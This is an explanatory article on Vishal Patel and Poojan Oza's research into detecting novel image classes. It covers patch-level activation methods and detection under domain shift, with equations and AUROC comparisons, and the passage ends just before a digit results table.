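# Vishal M. Patel's research on multiple-class novelty detection under distribution shift

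## New classes, changed appearances and the detector's task

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign pictures to a fixed list of classes. When an ordinary classifier receives a picture of something not on the list, it still returns one of the listed classes. Novelty detection is the part of machine learning concerned with identifying such pictures. The classes with training examples are the known classes, and a class that first appears when the classifier is in use is a novel class. When there are several known classes, the task is called multiple-class novelty detection.

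Vishal M. Patel, a computer vision researcher at Johns Hopkins University, published two papers on this task at the 2020 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), both with Poojan Oza, also of Johns Hopkins. Patel's page in the dblp computer science bibliography, *Vishal M. Patel 0001*, lists a 2010 doctorate from the University of Maryland, a former affiliation with Rutgers University, and earlier papers on recognising unknown classes and on adapting recognition systems to new kinds of images. *Utilizing Patch-level Category Activation Patterns for Multiple Class Novelty Detection* checks a prediction made from the whole image against what patches of the image show. *Multiple Class Novelty Detection Under Data Distribution Shift*, also written with Hien V. Nguyen of the University of Houston, deals with known classes that look different in use from how they looked in training, which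 the other paper does not address.

### A score and a threshold

The training data are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is one of the labels 1 to $K$. The designer uses these pairs to build a function $s(x)$ that gives any image a score, high for the known classes and low for everything else, and then chooses a threshold $\gamma$. The detector accepts an image if $s(x) \geq \gamma$ and otherwise rejects it as novel. It does not need to identify which known class an image belongs to. Oza and Patel give the example of an autonomous vehicle, which should stop and plan a new route when an object of a novel class is ahead, and may crash if its vision system mistakes the object for something familiar.

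The training data contain no novel images, but a designer can still set the threshold $\gamma$ from the scores of known images. *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection* (Perera and Patel, 2019), an earlier paper from the same department, takes this approach. A designer willing to reject 5% of known images sets $\gamma$ at the level that the other 95% exceed. It is impossible to tell from the known images alone how many novel images will also exceed it.

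Because the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, researchers usually compare scoring methods without fixing a threshold. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known images that pass against the share of novel images that pass, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen known-class image scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one. Suppose three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two novel images score 0.7 and 0.3. The known image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

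AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five scores drop by 0.3, it is still 0.83. But a threshold of 0.55, which used to pass all three known images, now passes only one. So a good AUROC on a new kind of image doesn't guarantee that an old threshold still works there.

### Confidence in the wrong answer

A classifier already supplies a candidate for $s(x)$. Its last layer gives each known class $j$ a raw score $f_j$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

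$$p_j = \frac{e^{f_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}}$$

The largest $p_j$ can serve as the novelty score, on the assumption that an image of a novel class will give every known class a low probability. But the $K$ probabilities add up to 1 for every image, with no share set aside for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores. With three classes, the raw scores (10, 5, 5) and (2, −3, −3) both give the first class a probability of 0.987, though the second image matched every class much less well. A novel image gets a probability of about $1/K$ for each class only if it matches all the known classes about equally, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this because every training image belongs to a known class.

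Perera and Patel trace part of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. Cross-entropy is also a relative measure, so the loss can be small even when the correct class has a low raw score, as long as the other classes score lower still. Dropping the softmax and thresholding the raw scores is not enough either. They trained a network on 128 classes of Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, with calculators among the known classes and playing cards among the novel ones. A picture of playing cards produced a high raw score for "calculator" because it activated some of the filters that count towards a calculator and too few of those that count against it.

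Oza and Patel show the same failure in probabilities. Their classifier labelled a rotary telephone, a novel class, as a doorknob with a score of 0.93, while a real doorknob got 0.90. It labelled a tambourine as a diamond ring with 0.89, while a real diamond ring got 0.85. No threshold on these scores would accept the doorknob and reject the telephone. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often the failure happens.

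The largest softmax probability is a poor guide to whether a given image is novel, but on average it ranks large sets of images fairly well. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, who proposed it as a baseline detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), warned that it misleads as a measure of confidence "when viewed in isolation". *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects AUROC figures from earlier work, including 0.96 for a classifier of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) tested against several other datasets, and 0.726 in a broader comparison. In *COOkeD* (2025), Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues still describe it as a widely used baseline. Many of the earlier tests, though, took the novel images from a different dataset, where the pictures differ in appearance as well as class, so the AUROC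 doesn't show which difference the detector picked up.

### Two kinds of shift

Let $P(X, Y)$ be the joint distribution of images $X$ and labels $Y$. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways this distribution can change between training and use. A covariate shift changes the image distribution $P(X)$ but not the set of classes, as when the lighting or camera changes or drawings replace photographs. A semantic shift changes the class distribution $P(Y)$, and $P(X)$ with it, because new classes bring new images. $P(Y)$ can also change without a new class appearing, for example when images of the digit 3 become more common, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues speak of semantic shift only when the test data contain classes that were absent from the training data.

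For example, Oza and colleagues treat the digits 0 to 4 as known and 5 to 9 as novel. They vary the style by switching between datasets. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. This gives four cases for a detector trained on MNIST, since a digit can be known or novel and its style can be familiar or new.

| Test image | What has changed | Right decision |
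|---|---|---|
| A 3 in the MNIST style | Nothing | Pass |
| An 8 in the MNIST style | Class | Reject |
| A 3 from a house number | Appearance | Pass |
| An 8 from a house number | Class and appearance | Reject |

A detector that rejected anything unlike its training images would wrongly reject the house-number 3 but get the other three cases right. The usual test of novelty detection contains only the two MNIST-style cases, so this detector would do as well on it as one that responds to class.

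Oza and colleagues ran a small experiment to show how distribution shift harms novelty detection. They trained an existing detector, the Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier (ALOCC), on the MNIST digits 0 to 4. ALOCC learns to restore clean images from noisy copies, and a second network scores the result. Its AUROC was 0.81 on MNIST and 0.63 on USPS, with the same digits known and novel in both tests. Known and novel USPS digits both scored lower on average than the MNIST digits. A uniform drop would have left the AUROC unchanged, as in the worked example above, so the fall to 0.63 means that the ranking of the scores also got worse. A threshold chosen on MNIST would therefore work less well on USPS, because of both the worse ranking and the lower scores.

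That result comes from one detector on one pair of datasets. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*. They used DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in six domains, including paintings, clip art and the rough sketches of Quickdraw. They trained a classifier on 300 kinds of object in five of the domains and scored test images by softmax confidence. The AUROC for separating new objects from known ones, all in familiar domains, was 0.751. For separating known objects in the unfamiliar Quickdraw style from known objects in familiar styles, it was 0.804. Sketches of known objects, which a detector of new classes should accept as known, were therefore easier to detect by this score than new objects were. The size of the effect depends on the style, and when clip art was the unfamiliar domain, the second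 figure fell to 0.530, close to chance.

### When the style is the class

A good detector cannot always ignore style. FounderType-200, one of the four datasets in the patch-based paper, contains images of Chinese characters in 200 fonts, with 6,763 images per font. Oza and Patel treat each font as a class, taking the first 100 as known and the other 100 as novel, so the same character in two fonts belongs to two classes. The known and novel classes differ only in style, such as the weight of a stroke or the way it ends, which a digit recogniser should disregard. Here the detector should disregard which character is shown.

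The definitions still hold in this case, because they refer to labels without specifying what the labels stand for. But the case shows that no image feature is style by nature. The task determines whether a feature counts as class or style, so the same two images can differ in class under one labelling and only in appearance under another.

Long and colleagues turn this point into mathematics for a simple case. Let each known class $i$ be a Gaussian cloud of points with centre $\mu_i$, and let the classifier be linear. They define the *semantic difference space* as the span of the differences between the centres,

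$$S = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \ldots, \mu_{K-1} - \mu_K\},$$

and call everything at right angles to it the covariate space. Under mild assumptions about training, they prove that the classifier's weights vanish in the covariate space. A new class whose centre differs from a known one only in those directions is then invisible to any detector that relies on the classifier's output. Apply this to fonts: if every font covers the same characters, the characters average out of each centre, and the differences that remain are differences between fonts.

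Their experiments support this fairly well. They trained a second classifier on the same DomainNet images to name the domain instead of the object. Its AUROC on new objects was 0.514, against 0.751 for the classifier trained to name objects. Dogs gave a similar result. A network trained with 100 breeds as separate classes reached 0.740 on breeds absent from training, while a network trained with the same breeds merged into a single class "dog", alongside 99 other classes, reached 0.514. The theory does not fit practice exactly, however. Real networks are not linear, and the Quickdraw figure of 0.804 comes from a classifier trained to name objects, whose output, on a simple reading, should not depend on drawing style. Long and colleagues' explanation is that a large enough change of style also moves images along the directions that separate the classes.

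### Neighbouring tasks

One-class novelty detection is one of several tasks that resemble multiple-class novelty detection. In the digit example, its training data would contain only threes, and the detector would have to reject every other digit. Perera, Oza and Patel (2021) stress in *One-Class Classification* that a single class provides no contrasts between classes from which to learn useful features. When the digits 0 to 4 are known, a designer can use the five labels, even though the final answer is only "known" or "novel".

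Besides rejecting the 8, an open-set recognition system must also label the 3 as a 3. In practice the two tasks overlap. Perera and Patel say that open-set recognition methods are not optimal for novelty detection because the objectives differ slightly, but their own network also classifies each image it accepts, and they report its classification accuracy.

Out-of-distribution detection, as Yang and colleagues define it, is essentially the same problem as open-set recognition, but it is usually tested differently. Work on open-set recognition usually splits one dataset into known and novel classes, while work on out-of-distribution detection usually treats one dataset as known and others as novel, for instance CIFAR-10 as known and SVHN as novel. Perera and Patel consider novelty detection generally harder than out-of-distribution detection because its novel images come from much the same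 source as the known ones. A novelty detector might have to spot an unfamiliar breed among dogs, whereas an out-of-distribution detector might have to spot a house number among animals.

Authors use these names inconsistently. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues count a known class in a new style as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to handle it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) both call it out-of-distribution. The formal definitions vary too. Tamang and colleagues describe semantic shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of labels given an image, while Yang and colleagues refer to $P(Y)$. The differences in naming reflect a disagreement about whether a system should reject shifted images of known classes, and this affects reported results. Two papers can both report an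 AUROC for out-of-distribution detection when one counts the house-number 3 as an image to accept and the other counts it as an image to reject. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), many benchmarks contain no shifted images of known classes.

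## Comparing the whole image with its patches

Perera and Patel made two changes to how a classifier is trained because one had scored the playing cards as a calculator. The second change needs a reference dataset, an extra labelled collection of images from other classes that stands in for the novel ones. Oza and Patel designed their patch-based method to work without one.

### The 2019 method and its reference data

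The first change is an additional training loss, the membership loss. It puts each raw score $f_i$ through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1 regardless of the other classes' scores. For an image of class $y$ among $K$ known classes, the loss is

$$L_M = 5\,[1-\sigma(f_y)]^2 + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq y}\sigma(f_i)^2 .$$

The first term penalises a low score for the correct class, and the second penalises high scores for the others. In the earlier example, the two images have raw scores of (10, 5, 5) and (2, −3, −3), and the first class is correct. Cross-entropy is the same for both images, but the membership loss is about 0.99 for the first and 0.07 for the second, because the first image also scores high on the two wrong classes.

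The second change is to the filters in the network's last convolutional layer, each of which responds to some visual pattern. In an ordinary classifier, a filter that lowers the score for calculators usually raises the score for another known class, and a novel image such as the playing cards may not activate it. Perera and Patel wanted *globally negative filters*, which respond to a wide range of images and lower the score for every known class. They therefore trained two copies of the network together, sharing all weights except those in the last layer. One copy classifies the known classes and the other classifies the reference dataset. The shared filters then have to respond to the reference classes too, and those responses tend to lower the scores for all the known classes. At test time only the known-class copy runs, and its highest sigmoid score is the novelty score.

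In a test on Caltech-256, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.854. The membership loss alone raised this to 0.865 and the reference data alone to 0.864, but the two together raised it to 0.906. The choice of reference data also matters. The reference data in this test came from ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. In the paper's main test on Caltech-256, which used photographs of places instead, the full method reached only 0.869.

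In *Deep Learning Based Novelty Detection* (2020), a doctoral thesis that Patel supervised, Perera ranks novelty detection with several known classes and labelled outside data as the easiest of four versions of the problem. Oza and Patel object that many users can't get such data. Privacy rules may make biometric images unavailable, and companies often publish a trained network without its training images. The 2019 method also needs a label for every reference image. Users without such data can usually still start from a network that someone else trained on outside images. Perera and Patel had already pointed out that this is an indirect use of outside data, so "without reference data" here means without the images themselves.

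### Where the evidence for a class lies

Oza and Patel start from heat maps that show which parts of an image contribute to a prediction. Their classifier was about equally confident that a doorknob and a rotary telephone were doorknobs. In the heat maps, the activation was concentrated on the object for the real doorknob but spread over many parts of the image for the telephone. They assume that some such discrepancy exists for all novel images, and they train a network to detect it.

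Schultheiss, Käding and colleagues (2017) had already used the idea that a class has a characteristic activation pattern. In *Finding the Unknown*, they described each class by the units of a network layer that respond to it most strongly, and treated an image with a different set of strong units as novel. This worked less well as the number of classes grew, with AUROC in their tests falling from 0.72 with 10 known and 10 novel classes to 0.55 with 500 of each. Oza and Patel look at where in the image a class is active, instead of which units are active.

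This requires a score for each patch that depends on that patch alone. An ordinary deep network doesn't produce one, because its later layers combine information from large parts of the image. They therefore use BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. BagNet-33 is a version of a standard network, ResNet-50, altered so that each of its local outputs depends only on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, which produces one map per class. The image's score for a class is the average of that class's map. The average ignores where the patches are, so five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bike" than an actual bicycle. Even so, the correct class was among BagNet-33's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet test images.

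### Training on mismatched pairs

The full system has four parts. A global network $G$ turns the whole image $x_i$ into features $g_i = G(x_i)$, and a classifier $C$ turns them into probabilities for the $K$ known classes. The local network $R$, a BagNet-33, produces the $K$ patch maps. The novelty network $N$ then predicts whether the global features and a patch map match.

The global and local networks both learn to classify the known images, using the cross-entropy loss $L_{ce}$:

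$$L_{global} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{ce}\big(C(G(x_i)),\, y_i\big), \qquad L_{local} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{ce}\big(\mathrm{gap}(R(x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images and "gap" stands for global average pooling, the averaging of each map into one score.

The training of $N$ is the new part. Let $\tilde{y}_i$ be the class that the global network predicts for $x_i$, and let $r_i$ be the local network's map of that class on the same image. The pair $(g_i, r_i)$ is a match and gets the label 0. For a mismatch, the training procedure picks a random image $x_j$ from a different known class and takes $r_j$, the map of the *same* class $\tilde{y}_i$ computed on $x_j$. The pair $(g_i, r_j)$ gets the label 1. The loss is

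$$L_{novelty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L_{ce}\big(N(g_i, r_i),\, 0\big) + L_{ce}\big(N(g_i, r_j),\, 1\big)\Big].$$

Suppose $x_i$ shows a backpack and $x_j$ a ladder. $N$ receives the backpack picture's global features twice, once with that picture's backpack map and once with the ladder picture's backpack map. Only the map differs, so $N$ has to use it to identify the matching pair. The ladder picture's backpack map also contains some activation, because every image produces some for every known class. $N$ receives the map before averaging, so it can also use the positions that BagNet's class score ignores.

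All four parts train together on the sum of the three losses. If reference images are available, a fourth term penalises the size of the global network's final activations on them, with a weight of 0.001. Oza and Patel adapted this term from a loss in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) that pushes a network's responses to unknown images towards zero. The penalty does not use labels, so unlabelled reference images would in principle be enough, whereas the 2019 method needs labelled ones.

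At test time, the novelty score is the sum of the global network's score and the novelty network's score. This sum is high on known images only if $N$ contributes its probability of a match. The local network must also run on every test image, which noticeably increases computation time. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for BagNets and 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Oza and Patel illustrate the result with a tambourine, a novel class, which the global network labelled as a backpack. An ordinary fine-tuned network (one trained on other images first and then on the known classes) scored the tambourine 0.76 and a real backpack 0.85. Activation in the real backpack's map was concentrated on a few distinctive patches, while the tambourine's map had moderate to high values all over. The full method scored the backpack 0.83 and the tambourine 0.19, so a threshold of 0.5 would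 separate them.

How much of that drop comes from $N$ is unclear. Even if $N$ output zero, averaging that with the original 0.76 would give 0.38. Unless the printed 0.19 is the output of $N$ alone, joint training must also have lowered the global network's confidence in the backpack class.

### Results on four datasets

The tests follow Perera and Patel's design. Caltech-256 contains 256 kinds of object, CUB-200 has 200 kinds of bird, Stanford Dogs has 120 breeds, and FounderType-200 is the set of Chinese fonts. In each dataset, the first half of the classes, in order, are known and the rest are novel. Half of the known-class images are used for training and half for testing. Oza and Patel ran every test with each of two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper VGG16, as the global network. The table gives AUROC and marks the methods that used reference data with "reference".

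| Dataset and network | Fine-tuning only | Perera and Patel (reference) | Patch-based | Patch-based (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, VGG16 | 0.827 | 0.869 | 0.859 | 0.870 |
| Caltech-256, AlexNet | 0.785 | 0.807 | 0.826 | 0.847 |
| CUB-200, VGG16 | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| CUB-200, AlexNet | 0.909 | 0.947 | 0.952 | 0.965 |
| Stanford Dogs, VGG16 | 0.766 | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.873 |
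| Stanford Dogs, AlexNet | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.812 |
| FounderType-200, VGG16 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.876 | 0.898 |
| FounderType-200, AlexNet | 0.650 | 0.741 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Mean as published | 0.801 | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.879 |

The patch-based method clearly improves on fine-tuning, by 0.056 on average without any reference images. Its lead over the 2019 method is much less certain. Without reference data, it scores lower than that method on Caltech-256 and FounderType-200 with VGG16, and it leads on Stanford Dogs by only 0.002 and 0.003. More than three quarters of its average lead comes from one test, FounderType-200 with AlexNet. With VGG16 alone, the 2019 method scores slightly higher, at 0.886 against 0.883. The patch-based method is still useful to anyone who can't obtain the reference images that the 2019 method needs, because it matches that method without them.

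Oza and Patel also estimate that without reference data, the 2019 method would fall to about 0.80, the level of fine-tuning. This estimate is probably a little low, because the membership loss doesn't need reference data and on its own added 0.011 in Perera and Patel's test on Caltech-256.

With reference data, the patch-based method scores highest in all eight tests, though by only 0.001 on Caltech-256 with VGG16. The reference images help it most on Stanford Dogs (gains of 0.046 and 0.061, against 0.022 or less elsewhere), but this result needs some caution. Stanford Dogs is a subset of ImageNet, and Perera and Patel took their reference images for this test from ImageNet. If Oza and Patel did the same and nobody removed the dog images first, the reference images probably included breeds that the test counts as novel.

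The bird results are also in doubt. In *Learning Deep Classifiers Consistent with Fine-Grained Novelty Detection*, Cheng and Vasconcelos (2021) reran several of the older methods on CUB-200 and got far lower figures. With VGG16, fine-tuning reached 0.684 instead of 0.931, and the 2019 method 0.738 instead of 0.958. They did not run the patch-based method. Leaving out the birds lowers the averages to 0.814 for the 2019 method, 0.823 for the patch-based method without reference data, and 0.850 for the patch-based method with it, so the methods still rank in the same order.

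### What the mismatch training adds

Oza and Patel tested simpler versions of the system, using VGG16 and no reference data, to find out which part produces the gain. The global network alone averaged 0.841 and the local network alone 0.739. Adding their scores gave 0.837, slightly worse than the global network alone. The full method reached 0.883.

Simply adding patch scores is therefore not enough to improve detection. On Stanford Dogs, where the local network scored only 0.598, adding its score lowered the result from 0.766 to 0.741. The full method used the same kind of patch information and reached 0.827.

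The full method does much better than the simple sum, which also suggests that $N$ learned more than a possible shortcut in its training. A backpack map should usually be stronger on a backpack than on a ladder, because $R$ itself learns to classify images. $N$ could therefore solve much of its training task by checking whether the map is strong, without comparing it with the global features. If $N$ had learned only that, the full method would probably do about as well as the simple sum.

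The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatched pairs, though. The full method also has an extra network, and it trains all its parts together, which may improve the global features. A version that trained $N$ without changing $G$ and $R$ would have helped separate these effects.

### Where the premise is weak

During training, $N$'s mismatches are all made from known images, and they differ from the novel cases it has to detect. The backpack map of a ladder, a known class, should be mostly weak, since $R$ has learned that a ladder isn't a backpack. The backpack map of the tambourine, which is novel, was moderately strong almost everywhere. Training doesn't guarantee that $N$ will generalise from the first kind of map to the second, but the higher AUROC is indirect evidence that it often does.

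The premise that a known object activates its class at the object has exceptions too. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet often recognised a tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it up. In the font dataset, it is hard to say what concentrating on the object would mean, since the whole character carries the font's style. The method still improved on fine-tuning there, from 0.650 to 0.798 with AlexNet, so $N$ must be able to use differences between maps other than how focused the activation is. Oza and Patel show the contrast between focused and spread-out activation in a handful of heat maps and don't measure how common it is.

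Their published failures involve novel objects that closely resemble known ones. The method accepted a toad as a frog with a score of 0.97, higher than the fine-tuned network's 0.93. It accepted a mandolin as a guitar with a score of 0.81, lower than the fine-tuned network's 0.99 but the same as the score it gave a real ladder. Both instruments have a body, a neck and strings, and Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that patch-based detectors generally struggle with new objects built from familiar parts. The method also accepted a rifle as an AK-47, but this failure is partly due to the labelling, since an AK-47 is a rifle.

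The experiments don't test robustness to covariate shift, such as a change in the style of the known classes, because the known test images come from a random split of the same collection as the training images. Brendel and Bethge argue that a network trained on photographs relies on local details such as fur and will fail on cartoon-like images that lack them. If so, a drawing of a backpack might produce a weak or scattered backpack map, and $N$ could reject the drawing as novel.

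### Later results on the same tests

Other methods soon did better without reference images. *Multi-class Novelty Detection Using Mix-up Technique* (Bhattacharjee, Mandal and Biswas, 2020) blended pairs of training examples and trained a network to estimate how much of each known class the blend contained. A novel example should add almost nothing to the estimate for any known class. Oza and Patel cite this work but leave it out of their results table.

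Chu and Cao (2021), in *Multi-Class Novelty Detection with Generated Hard Novel Features*, compared it with the patch-based method and with their own new method. The new method uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real data. Here the generator produces feature vectors instead of images. An extra condition pushes these vectors towards points where the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the known classes, so they lie close to the known classes but outside them. The classifier then learns to give them low scores. On Stanford Dogs, the new method used 5,312 generated vectors in place of the 2019 method's 50,000 labelled reference images.

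Chu and Cao's method had an average AUROC of 0.916 over the same eight tests, against 0.858 for the patch-based method without reference data and 0.881 with it. The two patch-based averages are recalculated from Oza and Patel's own figures, so they differ slightly from the published means. The mix-up method averaged 0.876, based partly on Chu and Cao's own runs. The largest gain over the patch-based method was on fonts with AlexNet, where AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.946. Using newer networks as feature extractors raised the score of Chu and Cao's method on Stanford Dogs from 0.798 with AlexNet to 0.905 with VGG16 and 0.921 with ResNet-101.

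## Detecting new classes when the known ones look different

Both methods in the previous section train and test on images from the same collection. To work on images in a new style, a detector needs some information about that style, but labelling a new dataset takes time and money. Oza and colleagues therefore assume that the designer has labelled images in the old style and only unlabelled images in the new one.

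### The training data and the test

The detector trains on labelled images from a source dataset and unlabelled images from a target dataset. Each source image $x_s$ has a label $y$, which is one of $K$ known classes. Every target training image $x_t$ belongs to one of the same $K$ classes, so someone has to exclude novel images from the target training set. The test uses only target images, some from known classes and some from novel ones. For example, with SVHN (house numbers) as the source and MNIST (handwritten digits) as the target, the detector trains on labelled SVHN digits from 0 to 4 and unlabelled MNIST digits from 0 to 4. It must then accept a handwritten 3 and reject a handwritten 8.

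Open-set domain adaptation is a similar problem with different training data. *Open Set Domain Adaptation* (Panareda Busto and Gall, 2017) introduced it, training on unlabelled target data that included images of unknown classes. The source data also included images marked "unknown", from a different set of classes. *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) removed the unknown images from the source data but kept those in the target data. It also used the digits 0 to 4 as known classes and 5 to 9 as unknown, but its model trained on unlabelled examples of all ten.

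This difference matters because the usual way to handle a change of style is to make the target features resemble the source features. If the target data include eights and nines, this makes them resemble known digits too. Saito and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier that can reject images as unknown, with USPS as the source and MNIST as the target. Without adaptation, the classifier rejected 97.5% of the unknown digits but labelled only 32.3% of the known ones correctly. With gradient reversal, a standard way of matching features, it labelled 92.4% of the known digits correctly but rejected only 0.9% of the unknown ones.

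Their own method reached 91.2% and 97.6%. It adds an "unknown" output to the classifier, which is trained to give every target image a probability of 0.5 for that output. The feature network is trained to move that probability away from 0.5 in either direction, so each target image ends up either close to the known classes or rejected. The method uses the unknown images in its training data to learn what to reject, but the problem that Oza and colleagues pose has no such images in training. It is then reasonable to match all the target training images to the source, as two of their four baselines do.

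### Four baselines

The softmax baseline trains a classifier on the labelled source images and uses the classifier's largest probability as the novelty score. It does not use the target images.

ALOCC, the detector from the opening experiment on MNIST and USPS, does the reverse. It trains on the unlabelled target images, ignores the source and treats all the known classes as one. Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*, built it from two networks. A denoising autoencoder $R$ receives an image with added random noise $\eta$, compresses it and tries to restore the clean original. A discriminator $D$ learns to give high scores to original images and low scores to restored ones, while $R$ learns to make restored images that score highly:

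$$\min_R \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(R(x+\eta))\big)\big].$$

Another term penalises the difference between the restored image and the original. After training on the digits 0 to 4, $R$ should restore a 3 well and distort an 8, so that $D(R(x))$ is higher for the 3. Merging several known classes into one doesn't necessarily hurt detection much. In Sabokrou and colleagues' tests on Caltech-256, AUROC fell only from 0.942 with one known class to 0.923 with five.

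The third baseline adds gradient reversal to the softmax classifier. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, attached a second classifier, the domain classifier, to a network's features and trained it to tell source images from target images. The feature network trains in the opposite direction, towards features that the domain classifier can't tell apart. If $L_y$ is the loss for class labels, $L_d$ the domain classifier's loss and $\mu$ the step size, each training step changes the feature network's weights $\theta_F$ as follows:

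$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_F} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_F}\right).$$

The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ reverses the gradient. A special layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ during the backward pass, so ordinary training software can handle both aims at once.

Ganin and Lempitsky support the idea with a known bound on a classifier's error. The error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus half a measure of the distance between the two feature distributions, plus a constant. Bringing the distributions together tightens the bound. But the bound applies to labelling images when both datasets have the same classes, and it doesn't guarantee where the features of a novel class will fall.

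The last baseline combines ALOCC with gradient reversal. A shared encoder feeds ALOCC's decoder, a source-label classifier and a domain classifier. The novelty score combines ALOCC's score with the largest softmax probability.

### Redrawing each image in both styles

Oza and colleagues call this last baseline an ad hoc combination because one part removes the difference in style and a separate part learns to restore images. Their own model learns shared features by redrawing every image in both styles, and it has no domain classifier.

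A single encoder $F$ turns source and target images into features:

$$z_s = F(x_s), \qquad z_t = F(x_t).$$

The published equation has a misprint here and gives $F(X_s)$ for both, which would leave the target images out of the model. A classifier $C$ learns the source labels from $z_s$. There are also two generators. $G_s$ draws in the source style and $G_t$ in the target style, and each receives features from both datasets, which gives four kinds of picture:

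$$\hat{x}_{s \to s} = G_s(z_s), \quad \hat{x}_{t \to s} = G_s(z_t), \quad \hat{x}_{s \to t} = G_t(z_s), \quad \hat{x}_{t \to t} = G_t(z_t).$$

With SVHN as the source and MNIST as the target, $\hat{x}_{s \to t}$ is a house number redrawn in the style of a handwritten digit. Each style has its own discriminator, $D_s$ or $D_t$, which learns to separate real images in that style from generated ones. When a generator redraws an image in its original style, a reconstruction loss also penalises the pixel-by-pixel difference from the original.

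The source discriminator has a second output that classifies redrawn source images, which is possible because the source has labels. Oza and colleagues expect this output to help the generators when there are several classes. But in the losses as printed, the class term appears only in the discriminator's loss, so it can influence $G_s$ only through layers that the two outputs share.

The encoder's loss is

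$$L_F = L_{ce} + \lambda_1 L_{G_s} + \lambda_2 L_{G_t}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.03.$$

$L_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the source labels. The other two terms are low when the discriminators take the redrawn pictures for real ones. For the target style,

$$L_{G_t} = \mathbb{E}_{x_t}\big[\log(1 - D_t(G_t(F(x_t))))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x_s}\big[\log(1 - D_t(G_t(F(x_s))))\big],$$

and $L_{G_s}$ has the same form with $G_s$ and the real-or-generated output of $D_s$.

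The classification term makes $F$ keep whatever distinguishes a 3 from a 2, while the adversarial terms discourage it from keeping information about style. If the features of a house-number 3 also record its colour and background, $G_t$ has to produce convincing handwriting from two different sorts of input. Any trace of the house-number style in the output helps $D_t$ identify it as generated, and the error signal passes back through $G_t$ to $F$. $F$ can lower this loss by giving house numbers and handwritten digits similar features. The features don't need to record style, because each generator produces only one style.

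In the printed algorithm, the reconstruction losses update only the generators, so they do not train $F$ to keep the style details needed to copy a picture exactly. The algorithm also omits the step that trains $G_t$ on its adversarial loss, although the text includes that loss among the ones to minimise. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to add that step.

The losses do not guarantee that each class in one style is matched to the same class in the other. If $G_t$ redraws a house-number 3 as a convincing handwritten 2, $D_t$ does not penalize the error, because it scores only whether the picture looks real. The model relies on the shared encoder, and on a 3 having much the same shape in both datasets, to match the threes. Gradient reversal has the same weakness, since its domain classifier doesn't take class into account either.

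At test time, the novelty score adds the largest softmax probability to two quantities from the target generator, the discriminator's score for the redrawn image and the reconstruction loss. The paper doesn't give signs or weights for this sum. For a high score to mean "known", the reconstruction loss must count negatively:

$$s(x) = \max_j p_j(x) + a\,D_t\big(G_t(F(x))\big) - b\,\lVert x - G_t(F(x)) \rVert_1 ,$$

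with positive weights $a$ and $b$. The choice of $b$ could matter a great deal. The first term can't exceed 1, while a pixel error summed over a 32 × 32 image can run into the hundreds.

One part of the score can compensate when another fails. The classifier may label a handwritten 8 as a 3 with high confidence, but $G_t$ was trained to generate only the digits 0 to 4, so its reconstruction of the 8 should look wrong or differ from the original. This doesn't always work, because networks of this kind sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar images unexpectedly well, as Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Old is Gold*, a paper on improving ALOCC.

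### Results on digits

Oza and colleagues tested four pairs of digit datasets, with the same known and novel digits in each. They chose the settings by performance on source data, so they did not need target labels. The table gives AUROC on the target dataset.

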